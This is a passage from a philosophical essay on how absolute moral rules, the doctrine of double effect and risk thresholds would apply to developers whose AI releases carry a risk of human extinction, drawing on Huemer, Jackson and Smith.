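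Huemer argues that uncertainty is a problem for absolute rules. A rule against any act that might kill an innocent person would forbid almost everything, but few acts would be forbidden if the rule covered only those certain to kill. Double effect seems to escape this problem because people can know what they intend even when they can't know what will happen. But Huemer cites the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who doubt that anyone can be completely certain of their own intentions. D might unconsciously hope for a successor. If the slightest chance of a forbidden intention were enough to forbid an act, D would never be allowed to build anything. Huemer suggests that a defender of double effect could restrict the ban to conscious intentions, though this would excuse a successionist who had deceived himself about what he intended.

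He considers another objection more serious. Someone who intends to harm a person may not know whether that person is innocent, and the absolute rule doesn't specify how sure they must be. A soldier, for example, might aim at a man who is probably an enemy fighter but could be a civilian. This objection doesn't weaken a ban on A's project. Humanity includes every living infant, so A knows that some of the people A is trying to kill are innocent. The absolute ban on intended killing is therefore easier to apply to extinction than to many ordinary killings.

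An absolutist might also forbid everyone to take more than, say, a 0.1% risk of extinction, whatever their intentions. That would stop D as well as A, and intention would matter only below the limit. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and small risks can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the second problem with an example from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. He may shoot a skier only if the chance that the skier is acting innocently is below some limit. That chance could be below the limit for each skier even though the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. The marksman could then shoot either skier but apparently not both. In the same way, two releases that each carried a 0.06% risk of extinction would be permissible separately but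 not together.

One solution is to apply the limit to each potential victim, since neither skier faces more than the permitted risk of wrongful death. Huemer shows that this can have terrible results. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and then destroying that city, killing its million innocent inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier would have to destroy the city.

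The risk of extinction can't be spread this way, because each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that everyone dies. The solution for the skiers also fails for AI releases, since every release endangers the same people. The limit would have to cover the total risk from all laboratories. Huemer finds the equivalent rule absurd for criminal trials, where one jury would need stronger evidence of guilt because earlier juries had taken risks. The rule makes more sense for extinction, because humanity can be lost only once. Laboratories could share a limited amount of risk, much as fishing boats share a quota. A laboratory might then have to cancel a fairly safe release because its rivals had already used up the allowance.

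The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a compromise that caps benefits. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 units of harm. No benefit could then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit could justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. One could adapt this to extinction by counting everyone's death as 1,000 units of harm if it is a side effect and 2,000 if it is the aim. D could then never take a risk above 10%, and A could never take one above 5%. Unlike the absolute ban, this approach would not forbid A to cure a plague just because A hopes for a one-in-a-trillion chance that the cure leads to extinction. But the cap is hard to defend, because once the benefits were close to 100 units, saving another billion people would count for almost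 nothing.
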